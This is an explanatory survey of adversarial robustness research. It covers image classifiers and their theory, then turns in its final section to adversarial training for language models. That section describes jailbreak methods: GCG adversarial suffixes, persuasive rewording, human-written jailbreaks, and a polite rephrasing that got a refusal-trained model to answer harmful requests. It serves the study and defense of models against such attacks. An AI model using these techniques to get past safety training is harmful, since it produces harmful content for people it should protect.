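An ℓ∞ attacker prevents the errors from cancelling. The attack lowers a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, and every noisy weight adds its full size to that sum. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to about σ/√n. A typical clean input scores about d, and the attack takes away roughly εdσ/√n while noise still dominates the weights. To keep the score positive, n must exceed about ε²σ², and since σ² can be of order √d, the requirement becomes

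$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times this number is enough for ε up to ¼. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error rate of almost one half, however much compute it uses. This lower bound assumes that μ is random, with standard normal coordinates.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the best guess anyone could make about μ from n examples, which is a multiple of their average. If no coordinate of that guess exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given only those n examples, the two classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart.

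The requirement grows much more slowly with d than the number of points needed to check a ball, which grows exponentially. The factor √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, and multiplying by ε² at ε = ¼ reduces the CIFAR-10 figure to about 3.5. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it shows how the requirement grows with dimension but does not estimate how many photographs a network needs.

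The requirement can also disappear for other kinds of data. In a second model, every input number is +1 or −1 and matches a pattern for its class only slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

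Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far less training data than accuracy under attack did.

### Why robustness can need a larger network

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*: practical networks are too small to represent a robust classifier. They consider two classes whose points are at least 2ε apart. For n training examples in d dimensions and a small enough radius, they prove that a ReLU network with about nd weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can correctly classify every point within that radius of any training example. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, which is within the range of networks in use.

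A classifier can need exponentially more weights to be correct around new points. Li and colleagues place the data in a unit cube, with the first d − 1 coordinates of each point on a grid. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other. On clean data, the last coordinate is enough to identify the class. But an attacker can set that coordinate to exactly ½, and then only the position on the grid identifies the class.

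The proof allows any assignment of classes to grid positions, so a robust network has to memorise a list whose length is exponential in d. For some assignments, every ReLU network with fewer than about

$$\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/6}$$

weights is wrong under attack on at least a fixed share of the data, provided that the data do not neglect any part of the grid. With ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, this is about 10⁶¹⁵ weights.

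This result, like the hardness results for verification, concerns the worst case. The hard assignments give neighboring grid positions unrelated classes, whereas photographs that look alike usually show the same kind of object. Li and colleagues also show that for data on a k-dimensional manifold, a network whose size grows exponentially with roughly k, rather than d, is sufficient. But that guarantee covers only perturbed inputs that stay on the manifold, and an attacker who can change pixels freely can leave it.

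Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, give a more hopeful result. They prove that some large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked new data, if the data are good enough, the classes well separated and the perturbations small enough. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. Shi and colleagues also conclude that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

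### Patched images and averaged weights

Rebuffi and colleagues got more robustness out of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by combining two known techniques. CutMix replaces part of one image with a piece of another. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta$$

and uses the averaged weights for testing. CutMix alone stopped robust accuracy from declining late in training but did not raise its peak. Averaging alone helped less once overfitting began, because the average absorbed the worse weights. Together they raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 60.1% on WideResNet-70-16, a network with 267 million parameters.

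Averaging a network's weights over training helps because its mistakes change even when its accuracy does not. Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from one CutMix training run and tested them on 10,000 attacked images. On average, each snapshot made 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging the weights works somewhat like taking a majority vote of the snapshots' predictions.

Even the most basic augmentation improves robust accuracy substantially. Without weight averaging, a smaller network reached 42.3% robust accuracy with no augmentation and 53.7% with random crops that shift the image by up to four pixels.

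### Generated images

Part of robust training can be done without labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into ordinary error and a term that measures whether the model's answer changes under perturbation. A model can learn to keep its answer stable on unlabeled images. With extra photographs from a large web collection, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 65.9%, compared with 57.1% for the same model without them.

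Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, closed this gap without new photographs. They trained a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then adversarially trained a second network on a mixture of real and generated images. Robust accuracy rose to 66.1%.

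Even low-quality generated images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million blurry images. When these made up a fifth of each training batch, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points.

To explain such gains, they give conditions under which a sufficiently large network could learn as well from generated data as from real data. The classifier that labels the generated images must be right on realistic images, and the generator must have some chance of producing any realistic image. The generator must also not produce adversarial examples for the classifier, because the classifier would mislabel them. Random samples will usually meet this condition because random sampling, like random noise, rarely finds adversarial examples.

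Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used nearly the same training method with a newer diffusion model, and robust accuracy rose to 70.69%. The newer model's images looked no different to a person from the older model's, but they were statistically closer to real photographs. All four rows in the table use the WideResNet-70-16 architecture and ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255.

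| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with random crops | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 87.3% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from a newer generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Wang and colleagues also trained their network for more epochs when they used more generated images. It reached 65.5% with 1 million images and 400 epochs, 67.9% with 5 million and 800 epochs, and 70.7% with 50 million and 2,000 epochs, so the gain cannot be attributed to the number of images alone.

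Their largest run shows why generated images prevent robust overfitting. Each epoch used 50,000 images, four fifths of them generated, so 2,000 epochs made 80 million draws from a pool of 50 million generated images. The network trained on a typical generated image only once or twice, so it had little opportunity to memorise the ball around it. To lower its loss, it had to learn something that also worked in balls it had not yet trained on.

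These results limit how much either theory can explain. Every result in the table relies on the same 50,000 photographs, so the dataset contained more information about robustness than plain adversarial training extracted. Every row also uses the same architecture, so a lack of capacity cannot account for the 13.6-percentage-point difference between the first and last rows. Either theory may still apply to the remaining failures.

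Diffusion models may be useful to adversarial training for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes training a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved adversarial training across several settings and datasets.

### Scaling laws and a projected ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted the formula

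$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here L is the loss on test images, which combines clean and attacked performance. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, though E and B depend on image quality. As N and D grow, L approaches E but never falls below it.

According to the fit, model size (N) and training set size (D) should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' model was too large for its training set. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point more than their network with 267 million.

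The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁰, by their formula, for the model of Wang and colleagues. The gain of three percentage points over that model therefore required at least five times as much compute. Training used 500 million images with ten attack steps each, so the attack tried about five billion points, still a negligible share of the storable images in even one ball. The extra compute improved generalisation from one ball to another.

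The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited generated images of perfect quality. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. The runs used to fit the formula took at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extrapolates by more than nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that the kind of network and the training method stay the same. The forecast is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but weak evidence of exactly where accuracy would level off.

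Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the perturbed versions of these images and were about 25% less accurate than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 perturbed images perfectly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

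They judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid, meaning that the image no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the model and most of the human viewers chose the same wrong class. For about 7% of the test set, the ball of radius 8/255 apparently contains images where a good classifier should change its answer, even though that radius is supposed to be small enough to preserve the true label. Without those test images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

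The close match between the human estimate and the projected ceiling may be a coincidence. The human figure starts from the model's 73.71% and adds the images that people classified correctly among those the model got wrong, so a different model would give a different figure. The attack also targeted the model, not the viewers, and three colleagues are a small sample. The invalid images are stronger evidence because anyone can look at them, and they show that perfect robust accuracy on this test is the wrong goal.

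### The leaderboard and the loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel used the public leaderboard to compare the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across all robust models in that category.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss against best ordinary model | Average loss against similar architecture |
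|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model and is about 1.6 percentage points more robust. The ImageNet model is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer. Its robust accuracy of 62.12% is a large advance on the one-step training of 2020, which reached 43.4% on an easier test, with half the radius and a weaker attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so higher robustness may now be possible.

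The comparison with similar architectures better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs and sometimes far more training data. It is still approximate because Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for 94 of the models. Among exact matches, the average loss is 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

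More data need not reduce this loss. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in the same two data models Schmidt and colleagues studied, additional examples can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, however, the generated images helped raise the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 85.3% to 93.3%. The ordinary network that Bunzel uses as its closest match reaches 95.3%, so the loss shrank from about ten percentage points to two, even as robust accuracy rose.

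## Is high input dimension itself the cause?

Even the best robust models fail under attack on many images that they otherwise classify correctly. Several theorems suggest that, for certain kinds of data, better training could never remove such failures, because in a space with enough dimensions almost every point lies close to an error. These theorems do not appear to apply to photographs.

### Concentration of measure

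Take the surface of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and mark any half of its area, in one piece or in scattered patches. Then add every point within a distance ε of the marked part, measured along the surface. According to a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, take from high-dimensional geometry, the enlarged set covers at least this share of the sphere:

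$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

In three dimensions, enlarging a hemisphere by 0.1 raises its share of the sphere only from 50% to 55%. At d = 3,072, enlarging it by 0.05 makes it cover 98.7% of the sphere, and enlarging it by 0.1 leaves out about one point in seven million. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

For a hemisphere, a random point typically lies only about 1/√d from the equator, so nearly all of the opposite hemisphere is within a few multiples of that distance. The same concentration near the equator makes random noise a weak attack. An isoperimetric inequality that goes back to Paul Lévy extends the result to every other set that covers half the sphere, because a hemisphere gains the least area of all such sets when expanded by a given distance.

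If a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to a class, then nearly every point in that class is within a few multiples of 1/√d of a point with another label, whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

### How a tiny error rate puts errors near every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial task in 500 dimensions. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model must identify which one. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points.

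They also ran PGD from random points on the inner sphere and kept the search on that sphere, so the correct answer never changed. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that a model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere must have errors near most of it. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about

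$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The errors stay farthest from the other points when they all sit in one round cap, and in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate below two in a million.

In measurements of 60 networks of three designs, the distances were always close to this limit. The network with no errors in 20 million tests had an average distance slightly below the limit, which is about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

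The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors at all, and such models exist for this task. One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of squares,

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2+\alpha_2 z_2^2+\dots+\alpha_{500}z_{500}^2$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input, and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It is right everywhere if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such weights and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 weights fell outside the range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the bad weights average out. An attacker can shift that length onto the coordinates with the worst weights.

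High dimension therefore lets a badly wrong model pass any feasible random test, but it does not make the task hard. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) notes that a simple rule based on the input's length solves the task robustly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect robust classifier, which needs only a modest number of examples. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so this classifier uses the distances between points to tell which sphere they are on.

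Networks could also do better on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and whose average ℓ2 distance from the digits is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from the digits to its errors was only 1.3, about a fifth as far.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They look for a region that contains a given share of a dataset's images and has as few images as possible within ε of it. A classifier whose errors filled that region would be as robust as possible for its error rate. On most of the image benchmarks and radii they tried, the best robust models failed far more often than such a classifier would, so concentration cannot be the only cause of their failures. The method shows that such a region exists,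 but not that it is feasible to learn a classifier with those errors.

### Pixels in a cube, and enlarged digits

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem there, which covers even classifiers that make no errors on clean data. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of points spread evenly over the whole cube. If a classifier gives the class at most half of the cube, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error with probability at least

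$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This version includes a later correction to the exponent. For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and at least 98.6% of its members are within a distance of 1 of an error. The formula does not contain d, but the cube's diagonal has length √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. A distance of 1 is therefore a smaller relative change in larger images.

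The theorem guarantees very little for ℓ∞ perturbations. For example, suppose one class fills the half of the cube where the first pixel is below ½, and the other class fills the rest. A classifier that checks this pixel is always right, and an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can fool it on only about 6% of points.

The theorem also requires U to stay moderate as d grows. Shafahi and colleagues tested that condition by enlarging MNIST digits so that each pixel became a block of b by b identical pixels. They proved that this increases the best possible robustness by exactly a factor of b in ℓ2 distance. A classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones, and averaging shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of b. The images' ℓ2 lengths also grow by a factor of b, so the best possible robustness relative to image length stays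 the same, although d has grown by a factor of b².

Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks withstood perturbations twice as long each time the image's width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra vulnerability on these images came from ordinary training.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits at 56 by 56 pixels (d = 3,136) with CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072). CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, although the dimensions are almost equal. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

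### Classes that occupy tiny volumes

A class can have a very large U if its members lie in a tiny part of the cube, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that robust classification is possible only for data of roughly this kind. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of it lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−dε). Later work uses the term localised, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, an almost opposite property.

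In the proof, a point in a given class is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and it lies more than ε from any point given another label. These safe points form a shrunken copy of the region the classifier assigns to the class. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional set lies close to its surface, so the shrunken copy has a tiny volume. Most members of the class can be safe only if they fit into that volume.

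Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if the small sets are also far enough apart, since it can give each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set. In one of their examples on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with its points' distances from the pole evenly distributed, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The density at the pole is infinite, so the bounds based on concentration of measure are uninformative. If a flat cut separates the classes, about 10% of the polar class and almost none of the other class lie within 0.01 of the boundary, however large d is.

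Human vision is the main evidence that photographs belong in this favourable category. People recognise objects in pictures with millions of pixels, and perturbations that fool networks rarely change what people see. Pal et al. and Bubeck et al. both use this as evidence that robust classifiers exist. The comparison somewhat favours people, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, and the perturbed pictures that people see usually come from attacks on a network.

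### The same pictures at four sizes

MNIST and ImageNet differ in subject matter as well as input dimension. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues separated the two in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten AI image generators made a picture.

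For each dataset and size, they prepared four network designs in four ways, making 192 networks in total: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input. They then attacked each network with small gradient steps, stopped at the first wrong answer, and recorded the distortion that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

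The table converts their results for the most robust network at each size. The first number in each cell is the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value, in levels out of 255, and the second is the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

| Pixels per side | Input dimension d | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 6.6; 2.9 | 4.5; 2.0 | 2.2; 0.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 2.6; 2.2 | 3.1; 2.7 | 1.6; 1.4 |
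| 256 | 196,608 | 2.2; 3.8 | 2.4; 4.1 | 0.6; 1.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 1.7; 4.6 | 1.9; 5.2 | 0.5; 1.3 |

The change per pixel value needed to fool the network fell on all three datasets as the images grew. The total length of the change rose by factors of 1.3 to 2.6 between the smallest and largest sizes, but it would have had to rise by a factor of 6.25 to keep the change per pixel constant. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on the measure, though the change per pixel is closer to what a viewer notices. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, but it did not stop the decline in the change needed per pixel.

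Forcing one particular wrong answer also became easier. On Food-30, it took 3.6 times the mean squared distortion of an unrestricted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this extra distortion vanishes as d grows, but their proof again assumes that U stays bounded.

They also measured whether the classes are localised, and this assumption failed badly. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and calculated

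$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{d}$$

If λ were constant, the volume would shrink exponentially with d. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, which implies that the volume of a typical class fell from about 10⁻¹⁰⁷⁰ to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰. The other datasets showed the same trend. Even at 32 pixels per side, the bound for the cube is informative only for perturbations longer than 28, which is more than half of the cube's diagonal.

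The exact volumes are unreliable. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so the study made 36 to 100 altered copies of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing it. At 96 pixels there were still barely more images than dimensions, so the method also underestimates how much the images vary in their least variable directions, which accounts for part of the rise in λ. Much of the shrinkage is common to the whole dataset, so it is weak evidence of how far apart the classes are. Still, errors of this kind could hardly make a class with a moderate U look so small.

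The classes thus became more localised, which should make robust classification easier, but the networks became easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the design of the networks.

The study's measurements imply that the larger dimension did not force the loss of robustness. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average each four by four block of pixels and pass the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier on VegSeed would take a typical change of at least 6.6 levels, apart from small differences in how the study shrank its pictures. A change of 2.2 levels fooled the best 256-pixel network. The same holds for Food-30 (4.5 against 2.4) and ResynthDB (2.2 against 0.6). However, the networks for small images were usually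 less accurate on clean images, and the calculation does not show whether one network could be as robust as those networks and as accurate as the ones for large images.

Results from a network built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, suggest that fine detail plays a part. The network resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so its own input dimension never changes. Yet on Food-30, without any defence, the mean squared distortion needed to fool it fell by a factor of 6.5 as the original picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. An attacker can change only coarse patterns in an enlarged 64-pixel picture, but can control much finer ones in a 400-pixel picture.

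### How much of input space a network gives to each class

A network's class regions could be too large even if the real classes are small. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these inputs by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident, then estimated the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially.

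Samples from the region that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10, or about 20 by another method. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's samples varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, and the photographs again in about 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can move it into the region for cats. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, although even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than the photographs.

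This hypothesis attributes the vulnerability to the network, which would explain why robustness can fall even as the classes become more localised. The evidence is correlational, and the sampling method may overstate the measured dimension. Noise varies in every direction, so if a small change makes a network confident, the samples will keep most of that variation. A perfectly robust classifier would also need regions that extend in all d directions, because it must give the right label throughout the ball around each image. The number of directions therefore matters less than how far the regions extend along them.

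### When more dimensions help

Higher dimension can even protect some models. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that predict a number from an input in the unit cube and fit noisy training data exactly. Such a model must pass through every wrong value in its training data, so it has a spike at each of those points, and an attacker only needs to move an input to the nearest spike. With n training points, these models stop improving with more data once the attacker's radius exceeds about

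$$n^{-1/d}$$

For n = 50,000, this distance is 0.004 when d = 2 and 0.34 when d = 10, ignoring constants. The same number of points is spread more thinly in more dimensions, so the nearest spike is usually farther away. Adding training points brings the nearest spike closer and can make these models less robust.

The benefit is limited because the underlying function also becomes harder to learn as the dimension grows. For functions with a bounded slope, the best achievable squared error without any attack shrinks only as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. With n = 50,000, this factor is 0.004 when d = 2 but 0.16 when d = 10. A model in high dimensions may therefore have fewer spikes that an attacker can reach and still be wrong at nearly all inputs.

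### Four possible explanations

Bubeck and colleagues list four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; the data are sufficient but the computation is intractable; or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

The theorems for spheres and cubes support the view that no robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues also support it by showing that when a smooth function generates images from normally distributed numbers, a small change in those numbers can fool any classifier. Bubeck and colleagues reply that a function that produces realistic images may have to be so steep that this small change alters the image greatly. Human vision and the localisation of real classes also count against the view. It does hold for some individual images, such as the perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures that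 Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid.

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, data can run short because robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the shortage cannot be much worse than this if a robust classifier exists and the set of possible tasks is not too rich. A learner can list one robust candidate classifier for each possible task and discard those that fail on the training data. Each additional example makes a bad candidate less likely to survive, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Schmidt and colleagues' hard case has about 2ᵈ candidates, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But comparing 2ᵈ candidates is computationally infeasible in high dimensions, as is checking every image in a ball.

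Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem shows that this computational obstacle can exist. They construct a two-class task that can be learned quickly with a simple linear classifier, though not robustly. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many averages to find one, even for small perturbations. Such algorithms include logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks.

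The construction puts the robust information in a few randomly chosen directions of otherwise normally distributed data. The classes are far apart along those directions, but many of their averages match those of a normal distribution, so these averages are of little help in finding the directions. The theorem proves that such tasks exist, just as the worst-case results on verification prove that hard-to-verify networks exist. Nobody has shown that photographs resemble these tasks.

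The remaining explanation, that researchers lack the right algorithm, has gained the most support since 2018. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote, the best defence had less than 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the figure has since passed 75% without any new photographs. A more robust classifier is also easy to describe for the concentric spheres, the enlarged digits and the 256-pixel pictures, but training did not produce one. No experiment has yet shown whether the remaining failures on photographs come from a missing algorithm or an intractable computation.

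## What changes when the inputs are text?

For text, no ball around an input contains only the harmless changes. Adversarial training still needs a set of inputs to search, so that set must be defined by something other than a small distance from the original input.

### From pixels to tokens

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small models studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token slightly, as they could change a pixel by 8/255.

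Distance measured by the number of changed tokens has little to do with meaning. For example, inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer with a one-token change, and translating a sentence preserves its meaning even though nearly every token changes.

Safety training mostly avoids the problem by dropping the requirement that an altered prompt keep its original meaning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes the goal as a model that never produces harmful content, whatever the prompt. Any text could be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, so each training method searches only a smaller set of prompts.

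One common set keeps a harmful request and adds a suffix of freely chosen tokens. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of suffixes is

$$50{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{94}$$

Adversarial text is harder to find than adversarial images, mainly because gradients are a poorer guide in text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens, which is far too many to check. A computer checking 10¹⁸ suffixes a second since the Big Bang would have finished all those of seven tokens, but not those of eight. Yet the ball around one CIFAR-10 image contains far more candidates, about 10³⁷⁸⁰ storable images, and a few gradient steps usually find one that the model misclassifies.

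### Why gradients help less

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that typically has 4,096 entries in a model with 7 billion parameters. Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss with respect to all these numbers. If g is the slope at one position, and e(v) is the embedding of token v, then replacing v with another token u changes the loss by roughly

$$g\cdot\big(e(u)-e(v)\big)$$

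One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap, which means a million swaps for 20 positions and 50,000 tokens. But the slope is reliable only for small moves, and a swap is a jump between two separate points.

Tokens also interact, so the best choice for one can depend on another. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that reacts only when the last two tokens are the same. They compared a search that treats each token's effect as independent with one that recomputes the slopes after each swap. The first did better on their smaller models and the second on their larger ones, probably because larger models are further from linear.

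The standard attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the slopes only to shortlist token swaps. It runs the model on each shortlisted candidate, keeps the best one and repeats. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training method built on GCG needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example, while a ten-step attack on the embeddings needs 10 of each. On one graphics processor, a single weight update took 1,568 seconds with GCG and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack.

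### Training on attacks found by token search

The method with the expensive search is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024. It searches for suffixes that make the model more likely to give a particular harmful answer h, then trains the model to refuse. If x′ is the prompt with its suffix and s is a refusal, training lowers

$$\log p_\theta(h\mid x')-\log p_\theta(s\mid x')$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. A further term trains the model on ordinary conversations, because otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything.

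R2D2 defends well against adversarial suffixes but poorly against other changes to a prompt. *MixAT* (2025) tested an R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests. GCG suffixes succeeded on none of them, but persuasive rewording succeeded on 65% and jailbreaks written by people on 45%. The model also answered only 30% of a set of harmless questions phrased like its training prompts.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests.

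### How the cost grows with model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. Classification makes it easy to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Their main attack used GCG to choose ten tokens to append to the text. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text.

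On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. At every size, the success rate rose when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, so the attacker had the advantage. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

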